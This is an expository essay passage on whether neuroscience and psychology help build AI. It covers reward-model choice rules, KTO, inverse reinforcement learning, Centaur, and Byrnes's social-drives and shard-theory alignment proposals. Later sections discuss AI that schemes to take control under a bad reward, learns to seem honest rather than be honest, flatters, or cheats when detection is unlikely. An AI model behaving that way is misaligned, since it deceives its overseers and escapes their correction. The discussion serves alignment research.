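Gershman responds to these difficulties by expecting less from inspiration. He argues that researchers can't discover a computational principle from brain recordings alone, because they need a theory to know which details matter, and that theory has usually come from another field. He proposes looking instead for cases where engineers devise an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain. Such convergence is a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. It would be most useful for choosing among algorithms that do about equally well on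 existing tests.

One of his examples is that neurons fire somewhat unpredictably. Most of the proposed reasons for this, such as exploring new actions or sampling from a range of possibilities, came from engineering. Chips that use random, brain-like pulses can save a lot of energy, though it isn't yet clear which biological details are responsible.

A resemblance between an algorithm and the brain is weaker evidence for the algorithm if researchers would probably have found one even if the algorithm were on the wrong track. Suppose an algorithm has a 50% chance of being on the right track, and that researchers find something like it in the brain for 90% of algorithms that are. If they also find a resemblance for 60% of algorithms on the wrong track, finding one raises the chance only to 60%. If they find one for just 10% of those, the chance rises to 90%. The 60% figure for false resemblances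 may be closer to the truth, because neuroscientists often take their theories from AI and then look for signs of them in the brain, which is very complicated.

Gershman accepts that convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. Neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain uses backpropagation in its standard form, and engineers would have made a serious mistake by dropping it for that reason. Gershman also warns against measuring resemblance to the brain with a single score, which engineers could then optimise for its own sake.

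Convergence between AI and neuroscience can also be discovered too late to guide engineers. The most famous example of convergence is Sutton and Barto's reward-learning method, which neuroscientists linked to dopamine in 1997. By then, Gerald Tesauro of IBM had already used the method to build a backgammon program that played almost as well as the best human players.

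## Do psychological models of choice help machines learn what people value?

A very simple psychological model of choice has helped a great deal, because developers build most reward models on it. More detailed models have helped in small experiments where researchers already knew what mistakes people made. There is less evidence that they improve the training of large language models, and behaviour alone can't show which account of people's mistakes is right.

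### The rule inside reward models

Developers want language models to give answers that people prefer, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer. So they show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such comparisons they train a reward model, a network that predicts which output people prefer by giving each one a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A short formula turns two scores into a probability that a person picks answer i over answer j:

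P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_j − r_i))

Here r_i and r_j are the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If they differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If someone preferred an answer that the network had scored 1 point lower, that choice had only a 27% chance under the model, so training raises that answer's score and lowers the other's. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 points to every score would not change these probabilities.

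The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar rule in 1927. He thought each option produces a feeling whose strength varies from moment to moment, and that people choose the option with the stronger feeling at the time. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula above in 1952, and reward modellers usually call it the Bradley–Terry model. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available.

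Psychology deserves some credit for this rule, but engineers would probably have found it without psychology. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the same formula in the 1920s to rank chess players. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences, and logistic regression is one of the most common methods in statistics. The book adds that using the rule does not mean claiming that human values are literally a single number.

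### How people break the rule

People often think two answers are equally good, but the rule doesn't allow for ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as one of the rule's limitations, along with the assumption that preferences form a consistent ranking. It also notes that the rule combines all of an answer's qualities into one number, so an answer that is safe but unhelpful gets a single score for both safety and helpfulness.

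Groups can violate the ranking assumption even when every member is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, even though two of the three annotators agree on each pair. Individuals can also have cyclical preferences when different qualities decide different comparisons, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning.

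Pairwise comparisons can also hide disagreement between annotators. If half of them always prefer shorter answers and half always prefer longer ones, the vote on any pair of short, medium and long answers is 50–50, just as it would be if nobody cared about length. Asking each annotator to rank all three would reveal the difference, because only two of the six possible orders would occur. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot in general identify such groups, and that researchers need rankings of at least three answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the usual interpretation of these models assumes each answer has a fixed true value and that the randomness comes from which annotator judges it.

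Several researchers have tried richer rules. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a preference model that can represent cycles. Rémi Munos and colleagues replaced the single score with a game between two players, each trying to produce answers that people would prefer to the other's. For its Llama 2 models in 2023, Meta also asked annotators how much better the preferred answer was, and trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two scores when the difference was bigger. This training slightly improved accuracy, but Meta dropped it for Llama 3 a year later because the benefit had shrunk as the data grew, as usually happens with a helpful prior.

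The simple rule is still standard. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a "useful approximation of human preferences that often works well". Many faults of reward models have little to do with the choice rule. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if most of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, a reward model may favour those qualities even where they are irrelevant. A better theory of how people choose between two answers would not fix that, because the model has learned to reward the wrong features of the answers.

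### Does prospect theory make better training?

The clearest attempt to put more psychology into language-model training is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each extra dollar matters less the further they are from that point, and losses matter more than equal gains. People also overestimate the chance of rare events. From experiments with money, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value of an outcome z, relative to a reference point z0, as

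v = (z − z0)^0.88 for a gain

v = −2.25 × (z0 − z)^0.88 for a loss

Gaining $100 is therefore worth about 58 units, while losing $100 is worth about −129.

KTO needs only single answers that somebody has marked good or bad, rather than pairs. For each answer, a program calculates r, the logarithm of the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one. A positive r means that training has made the answer more likely. The reference point z0 is an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the original on average. Training then tries to increase

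v = σ(β(r − z0)) for a good answer

v = σ(β(z0 − r)) for a bad answer

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and β controls how quickly the curve flattens.

These formulas retain little of prospect theory beyond a reference point and a curve that flattens in both directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original curve because its exponent made training numerically unstable. They left out the theory's account of how people misjudge rare events, since people don't see the full range of answers a model might give. They kept separate weights for good and bad answers but set both to 1 by default, which removes loss aversion, the theory's best-known feature.

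KTO nevertheless performed well when Ethayarajh and colleagues compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that applies the comparison rule to pairs of answers without training a separate reward model. With the same starting model and data, the KTO-trained model solved 53.5% of school mathematics problems and the DPO-trained model 40.0%. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks the scores were 52.6% and 44.1%, and on general knowledge the two models scored almost the same. A model trained with KTO on only one answer from each pair still solved 50.0% of the mathematics problems. With Pythia, an older family of models, however, the two methods did not differ significantly.

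Ethayarajh and colleagues changed parts of the formula one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the reference point lowered the mathematics score by 4 percentage points, and replacing the S-shaped curve with one more like DPO's lowered it by 11. The formula's shape therefore mattered, but this doesn't show that it worked because it matches human psychology.

Copying human loss aversion did not seem to help. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. The closest setting tested, which gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, reduced the reasoning score from 52.6% to 30.5%. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers equal or somewhat greater total weight, whereas loss aversion would suggest giving them less. They think, though, that tasks such as avoiding toxic language may need more weight on bad answers.

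A simpler explanation is that the S-shaped curve limits the damage from bad labels. The curve's slope determines how strongly an example affects training. It is 0.25 in the middle but only about 0.018 at x = −4, where the model is far from matching the label. DPO's curve has a slope of about 0.98 there. Such an example therefore has little effect on training under KTO, which helps if the label is wrong but hurts if the example is just difficult. This explanation requires no theory of human choice, and Ethayarajh and colleagues give it as one reason for their results.

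Later work by other groups also weakens the case for the psychology. Seungjae Jung and colleagues showed in 2024 that an ordinary classifier, trained to tell good answers from bad ones, performed about as well as KTO and DPO on paired data. The same year, Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen compared many training methods on a standard test of chat quality, and KTO scored below DPO in all four setups. Neither result rules out some benefit from prospect theory, but KTO's early lead evidently depended on the models, data and tests used.

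KTO remains useful because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are cheaper to collect than comparisons. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, uses it partly because it works with unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves write that how people value money gambles is "almost certainly different" from how they judge text.

### Inferring values from behaviour

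Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want from what they do, rather than from their comparisons or ratings of a machine's output. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse method looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour observed. A machine that has inferred a driver's destination, for example, can find another route when a road is closed, whereas one that only copied the driver's turns would be stuck.

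The method needs an assumption about how people act on their values. A common one is that they choose actions in proportion to

exp(β × value)

When β is 0, people choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. With two options and β = 1, the rule is the same one that reward models use. If someone chooses a café over a doughnut shop nine times out of ten, β times the difference in value must be about 2.2. These choices determine only the product, so the difference could be 2.2 with β = 1, or 22 with β = 0.1.

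This rule treats mistakes as random and large ones as rare, which doesn't fit procrastination. Suppose filing a tax form takes someone 6 units of effort and brings a refund worth 10 units the next day. Suppose they also discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Today the effort counts as 6 and the refund as only 5, so they put it off. They plan to file tomorrow, because from today's perspective the effort would count as 3 and the refund as 3.3. But when tomorrow comes, the values are 6 and 5 again, so they never file, even though they value the refund more than the effort.

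Given the true values, a program that models mistakes as random, with β = 1, would predict a 98% chance that this person files on any given day. If it had to estimate the refund's value from their behavior instead, then after 20 days without a form it would infer that the refund is worth less than 6 to them, and an assistant acting on that estimate might delete the reminder. A program given the person's discounting pattern, and their plan each day to file the next, could infer that the refund is worth between 9 and 12. Not filing today means that half the refund's value is less than 6, so the refund is worth less than 12. Planning to file tomorrow means that a third of its value is more than 3, so it is worth more than 9.

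Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and how heavily they discount the future, all together, from their choices. Their examples use a small simulated town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One simulated person sets out for the café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. Someone who simply liked doughnuts would have little reason to take the detour, so it is evidence that this person prefers the café.

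In one test, the simulated person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. A program without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The full program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café, but with a margin of error of 7 points, this is hard to distinguish from an even split.

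Other explanations often fit as well. Someone who walks past a closed noodle shop and ends up at the café may be avoiding temptation, or may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. When people explained a single trip without knowing the person's history, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program's inferences matched theirs. This caution is sensible, but it means even a program with the right model of human psychology may need a lot of evidence about one person.

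### Can behaviour separate values from mistakes?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone is not enough to infer what a person values, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward function R, which represents the person's values, and a "planner", which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases.

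Suppose a person always chooses tea over coffee. Each row of the table predicts this perfectly.

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tea and never errs | 1 | −1 | Picks the highest value |
| Wants coffee and always errs | −1 | 1 | Picks the lowest value |
| Has no preference | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the values |

The first two rows describe a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R. They behave identically in every situation, so further observation cannot tell them apart. But an assistant would bring tea if it accepted the first description and coffee if it accepted the second.

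Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing the sign of both the values and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so an explanation and its opposite are almost equally simple. A short program can also describe people as wanting exactly what they do, and so never making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account is more complex, because it has to reproduce the same behaviour and also divide it into wants and errors. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible account is short.

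Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's values or rationality that can't be derived from observation. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the perfect minimiser. But it doesn't settle whether a smoker who says they want to quit values smoking or is failing to stop, and an assistant would face questions like this.

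Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that a similar argument would imply that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, which they seem able to do. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that absurd explanations are always simpler. It is a weaker answer to the problem of opposite signs, because the two explanations there are about equally simple.

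Another reply is to ask people what they want. Their answers are useful, but answering is also behaviour, so an observer still has to assume that people are more often right than wrong about themselves. Looking inside the brain would add evidence, because two systems that behave identically can work differently, but someone would still have to decide which brain process counts as a value.

One could also treat biases as sensible ways of using limited time and brainpower. Forgetting a minor errand might then be a reasonable way to save effort rather than a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach could in theory provide a prior over planners, but that it would be extremely difficult in practice and would assume that human goals are roughly evolution's goals.

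Psychology experiments can supply some of the missing assumptions. An experimenter who pays people for points can fairly safely assume that they want points, and can therefore measure their errors directly. Those measurements are hard to apply to choices about careers, friends or health, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

### Learning people's biases instead of assuming them

Learned systems have often outperformed expert rules, so engineers might hope to learn people's biases from data too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* by training a network to imitate a person's planning. They still had to start by assuming either that people plan nearly optimally or that their rewards are known for some tasks.

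Shah and colleagues found that learning how people plan could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But their network could only approximate planning, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need a middle ground between flexible learning and known human biases. A better network might change that balance, since the loss came from the planner they used rather than from learning biases in itself.

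An engineer can't assume that a roughly right model of human choice will give roughly right values, though in some settings it will. In 2022 Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that small, deliberately constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they also identified conditions under which the error grows only in proportion to the mistake in the human model. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate were more pessimistic, and found that very mild mistakes in the assumed model can lead to very large errors.

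A person's bias can make it easier for a machine to learn what they value, if the machine models the bias correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example in which a person stands near a dangerous hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals what they want. But Chan, Critch and Dragan also found that treating a person's bias as random noise could be worse than ignoring their behaviour.

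People's mistakes also change as they learn. A new chess player loses pieces without meaning to, but does so less often after a year. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer the preferences of a person who is still improving. They prove that some methods work under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that for others no such guarantee is possible.

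### Centaur, a learned model of human choices

The largest attempt to learn human choice from data is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, covering gambling, memory, learning, planning and other tasks, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to predict what each participant did next.

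Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data and compared it with 14 hand-designed models, including one based on prospect theory. Centaur did better in all but one experiment. On average, it gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the hand-designed models and 56% for Llama without the extra training (geometric means, calculated from the published scores). Centaur also did better than Llama on some new tasks, including logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data.

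The comparison was somewhat unfair to the hand-built models because it used one set of parameters for everyone. Researchers normally fit such models to each person and then predict that person's later choices. Still, before any training on the experiments, a general language model predicted choices almost as well as the models built on decades of specialised theory, and after training it predicted them better. General methods similarly overtook specialised ones in speech recognition.

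However, predicting choices is only part of learning values. A perfect version of Centaur would predict what a person would do in every situation, which is the starting assumption of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It could predict that a smoker will light another cigarette without showing whether the smoker wants to.

Centaur is also less human-like when it isn't given a person's earlier choices. In the tests above, it was given a participant's real choices up to each point and predicted only the next one. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) instead had it play through whole experiments by itself. In one, the better of two options changed halfway through. People usually notice and switch, but Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the old option. A model can predict individual choices well and still fail in this way.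 For example, a rule that always repeats the last choice is right on most trials for a person who seldom switches, but it never switches when it plays by itself.

Binz and colleagues had run similar tests and found that Centaur behaved like people, including on a task where people explore unfamiliar options more when they have more turns left. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of turns left had no such effect on Centaur in the same task. Binz and colleagues had looked mainly at total reward and at how strongly Centaur favoured informative options, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how its choices changed with the turns remaining. Centaur can apparently match people on average and still miss the pattern that the experiment was designed to reveal.

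Critics also suspected that Centaur ignores the tasks and exploits patterns in people's answers. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat the hand-built models on all four tasks. When it was given only the previous choices, it beat them on two.

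In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models trained on the same data. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When they also hid what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, the models did worse than guessing. So these models do use the content of the tasks, but get most of it from the individual trials rather than the instructions. Centaur itself might differ, but a model with only 0.6 billion parameters could match it on new participants in familiar experiments.

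New kinds of experiment were much harder to predict. Oh and Gobet trained 14 models, and only three of them beat the best language model without such training on 18 experiments from outside the training data. This seriously limits their use for predicting real-life choices, which differ from laboratory tasks more than those tasks differ from each other.

Ordinary chatbots are not a good substitute for models of human choice. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), from many of the researchers behind Centaur, reports that training a language model to be an assistant makes it match human behaviour less closely, and that the gap has grown in newer models. Earlier work had found that more rational behaviour replaced human-like biases, which is useful in an assistant but makes it a worse model of its users.

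Psychologists also object that predicting behaviour does not explain it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks the basic limits of a human mind and behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. Jeffery Bowers found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

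Binz and colleagues do give one example of how a model like Centaur could lead to an explanation. In an experiment where people chose between two products using four expert ratings, they used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy. According to its description, people count positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not, and found that people had followed the better expert even against the majority. A revised rule that combines both considerations predicted the choices as well as Centaur did, and it is short enough for a person to read and check.

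## Could an AI be made safe by copying human social drives and value learning?

Copying people's social drives and the way they learn values might make an AI safe, but nobody yet knows which drives to copy or how to write them down for a machine. These proposals would give an AI whatever makes people care about one another, so that it develops good values of its own instead of inferring people's values from their choices. The most detailed proposal relies on brain circuits that neuroscientists have not found, and the method with the best results in language models used little neuroscience.

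### Byrnes's two-part brain

Steven Byrnes thinks that human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that somebody will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent it. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, he expects the result to be a kind of reinforcement learning system. Its programmers would have to write a reward function without knowing what it should be. Byrnes expects that if they chose badly, a capable enough system would scheme to take control. Sutton's plan to build a machine that learns continually from experience would also leave its programmers to choose a reward function.

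Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with random connections and learns during life. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that produce innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry, and act as the brain's reward function. The dopamine research described earlier concerns how the brain learns from reward, whereas Byrnes asks what makes something rewarding.

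That is hard to explain for social feelings. The pattern of activity in the cortex that means "my friend is embarrassed" has to set off a feeling, but each brain learns its own concepts, so genes can't specify in advance which pattern that will be.

### How sympathy could arise

Byrnes starts with crude innate detectors. A circuit in the brainstem might react to anything that skitters like a spider. A second circuit learns what the cortex was representing when the first one reacted, so that eventually a cobweb or the word "spider" also triggers the reaction. Detectors for faces, voices and touch could likewise signal that another person is present, and through learning, merely thinking about someone could come to trigger the same signal.

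The brain also has to work out what the other person feels. Byrnes proposes that it learns from its own experience which cortical patterns go with pleasure and which with pain. When the signal for another person comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling the cortex represents in that moment probably belongs to the other person. The steering circuits can then register that someone else is in pain.

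A last step turns this into reward. Byrnes describes it with circuit diagrams, but a simplified version in numbers would be

reward = importance × friendliness × how happy the other person seems

Suppose Anna sees that Ben is miserable, which counts as −4, and the encounter has an importance of 0.5. If Ben is a friend, with a friendliness of 1, Anna's reward is −2 and she wants to help. If Ben is an enemy, with a friendliness of −1, her reward is +2 and she enjoys his misery.

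The same circuit could also explain why people want approval. Anna's circuit responds strongly when Ben makes eye contact or calls out a greeting, and at those moments Ben is usually thinking about her. She would therefore learn to want Ben to feel good about *her*. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, November 2025) divides the circuit's effects into four groups.

| | Ben is not thinking about Anna | Ben is thinking about Anna |
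|---|---|---|
| Anna sees Ben as a friend | Sympathy: she wants him to be happy | Approval: she wants him to think well of her |
| Anna sees Ben as an enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants him to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes's account attributes compassion, spite, status-seeking and much of why people follow social norms to one circuit, which would be remarkable if true. He says that his confidence falls as the account goes on, and that as far as he knows nobody has identified the cells that would mark someone as friend or enemy. In one experiment he cites, rats freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. He points out that the rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, which wouldn't require them to read its feelings.

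One reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier and still want to defeat his side. Byrnes answered a similar question about "frenemies" by saying that people can switch rapidly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because rapid switching could explain almost any mixture of feelings.

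Byrnes suggests looking for part of the circuit by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing which cells it sends signals to, and studying those cells one by one. The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still has "a sketch" in its title.

### From a circuit to a reward function

Even a confirmed circuit would still have to be turned into a reward function for a machine. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes that programmers would first need to know which of the AI's learned patterns stand for human emotions. He leans towards letting the AI watch a great deal of video, then inspecting its network to find and label those patterns. Existing face and speech recognition software could signal to the AI when it was dealing with a person.

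The programmers would then make the labelled feelings produce reward. An AI might learn sympathy from video alone, but it can't learn to want approval without live people who react to it. The programmers could choose whose approval counted, and Byrnes would leave out schadenfreude and provocation.

Nobody has a complete account of human emotions to base the labels on, and the labels would also become less reliable over time. If the programmers stop updating them, they lose their meaning as the AI learns new concepts. Even if the updates continue, the AI will eventually reach situations in which the labels reward the wrong thing. In speech recognition, more data usually corrected a designer's mistake, but here the new data would come from the same faulty measure.

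*We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives a simple example of such a fault. Punishing an AI for lying amounts to punishing it for getting caught lying, because the programmers can punish only the lies they detect.

The drives themselves can also have bad effects. An AI with only sympathy might put everyone on a heroin drip because that would make them feel good. Sympathy can also encourage neglect, because a person upset by someone's suffering can look away or decide that the sufferer doesn't matter. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval holds people back from drastic forms of kindness. But that wish also leads to flattery, and he expects an AI would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because people react to how it seems.

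Byrnes would therefore try to get honesty from another source. A person who hates being confused and loves understanding things may come to admire people who explain them well, and then take pride in doing the same. He hopes an AI could develop this way into a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that tells people what they would rather not hear. He admits this resembles his own temperament. He writes of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but thinks the alternatives are worse.

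Researchers disagree about whether to design rewards this way. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that engineers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but neglected the signals networks learn from, and that neuroscience has most to offer there. *The Reward Problem* applies Sutton's bitter lesson to rewards and concludes that researchers should stop writing reward functions by hand. Learning cannot fully replace reward design, because something has to define success for the learner. But a reward function based on a wrong theory of sympathy would be a fixed rule like those that did badly in speech recognition.

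### Would the drives survive power?

Human social drives evolved in small groups whose members could watch and punish one another. At the end of 2025, Byrnes's biggest worry about his approach was that these drives may have good effects only in agents that think at human speed, live in human society and face others of similar power.

Suppose someone would gain 10 by cheating and lose 50 if caught. On average, they gain by cheating if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Among equals the chance may often be higher, but an AI far more capable than people could make it negligible. If people are honest mainly because they might get caught, copying their drives would not keep such an AI honest.

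Byrnes replies that fear of getting caught only partly explains why people behave well. He is proud of being honest and cares about it even when the other person wouldn't mind a lie, yet he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them. Some people also want the approval of Jesus or a cartoon character, which they could not get by manipulating anyone. He also thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive extreme inequality, but only if they develop in the right way. These examples show that such motives can survive, but they don't show that anyone could reliably bring this about. Lee also still had voters and neighbouring countries to consider.

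Parents may be a better example, since they are vastly more powerful than their babies and mostly look after them. *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI* suggests that evolution solved an alignment problem here, but adds that the solution isn't fail-safe, because some parents neglect or abuse their children. Parental love is also directed at particular children, and it doesn't make people kind to everyone weaker than themselves.

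Goodwill also varies between people. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes attributes a common type of sociopathy to a very weak or absent wish for approval. Sociopaths can be intelligent, so intelligence does not guarantee goodwill. But if these drives vary in strength, programmers could in principle make them stronger in an AI than they are in most people. They would need to know the right strength, which Byrnes says is an open question.

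Minai (2025) argues in *Position Paper* that the abilities that make a general AI useful, such as autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning, also allow it to deceive and disobey, so people should expect no more from it than from well-behaved humans and trained animals. That expectation is probably realistic for machines of roughly human ability. But society can tolerate a few dangerous people because everyone else can restrain them, which would not work with a system that nobody could restrain.

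### Shard theory

Byrnes concentrates on the innate reward function. In 2022 two other alignment researchers, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, proposed a theory of how learning from rewards produces a person's values. They call these values "shards", learned tendencies that become active in particular situations because similar behaviour was rewarding there before. In one of their examples, a baby happens to drink some juice and likes the sugar. The brain strengthens whatever led to the juice, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for it next time. As the child learns more about the world, the same tendency can produce plans, such as going to the kitchen to look for juice.

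A learner therefore need not come to want reward itself. Many people could get intense pleasure from a drug but avoid it because they care about their family or their health. Turner and Pope also argued that alignment researchers had neglected rich evidence from how people develop values. Billions of people have grown up with roughly the same innate rewards, and most came to care about other people and things outside their own heads. Turner and Pope thought this process was a better guide to training an AI than evolution, which never trained anyone's values directly.

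The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory treats the mind as almost a blank slate. Twin studies suggest that genes explain a good part of how people differ in personality and values, which would be surprising if everyone learned their values from a few crude rewards. But genes could affect values by making some innate drives stronger in some people than in others. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says he usually prefers this explanation of personality differences to one based on childhood. On this account people could still learn their values, but if those values depend heavily on innate drives, an AI without those drives might learn quite different values from the same upbringing.

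Shard theory and Byrnes also differ on how long a learned value lasts. Turner and Pope argued that values can last because they lead people to avoid experiences that would change them. For example, a person who avoids a drug never gets the reward that would create a craving for it. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that the brain never stops learning, so a desire fades if it no longer predicts reward. Giving an AI good values early might be enough if Turner and Pope are right, but if Byrnes is right, the reward function has to stay correct for as long as the AI keeps learning.

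Turner tested some of these ideas on a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In 2023, Turner and colleagues reported that changing the network's internal activity, without retraining it, made it largely ignore the cheese. This fits the idea of separate tendencies that depend on the situation, though many other theories also predict that a network could learn two habits.

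Pope became optimistic about alignment in general. Later in 2023, Nora Belrose and Pope argued that AI is easy to control, partly because developers can adjust every connection in a network, whereas evolution had to shape human values through crude rewards. Turner has since worked mostly on ways to steer and train language models. Neither Pope nor Turner has given shard theory a precise mathematical form, and it has mainly influenced how researchers think about reward.

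### Borrowing from prosocial people and from evolution

Many plans for safe AI rely on a human judge, for example to decide which of two AIs has won a debate. Cameron Berg, who has a background in cognitive science, pointed out in 2022 that nobody would want a psychopath in that role, so something about ordinary social and moral thinking must make other people seem trustworthy enough. Berg proposed using mathematical models from cognitive neuroscience to find the algorithms responsible and building improved versions of them into an AI. If that worked, the human judge might become unnecessary.

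People are also jealous, short-sighted and overconfident, so copying them has risks. Berg would leave out traits such as envy, but conceded that good and bad traits may be hard to separate. An AI that loved its neighbour might hate anyone who harmed its neighbour. Berg's stronger reply was that people can recognise and criticise the faults in their own values, and an AI could learn to do the same. But people also use this ability to find excuses. Trust in a human judge depends not only on the judge's instincts but also on decades of experience and the knowledge that other people can overrule a bad decision. Researchers could at least test the effect of power by giving some simulated agents far more computing power than others and seeing whether they still cooperate.

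In 2023, Miller made a broader case for copying nature. He cited neural networks, convolutional networks and reinforcement learning as technologies inspired by biology, and asked whether evolution had also solved something like alignment. Genes can't encode in advance everything an animal will encounter, so they build a brain that learns from reward. If the brain finds the wrong things rewarding, the animal dies or fails to reproduce.

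Miller uses the example of a 1991 computer simulation in which David Ackley and Michael Littman gave virtual creatures two networks. One chose actions and learned from experience, while the other evaluated how well things were going and kept its inherited settings for life. A creature that inherited a liking for predators would learn to run towards them. Over many generations, selection favoured creatures with better evaluation networks.

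The engineering record only partly supports Miller's examples. For convolutional networks and reinforcement learning, engineers borrowed a general structure that made systems more capable, but they did not copy an animal's motives, let alone make a machine care about people.

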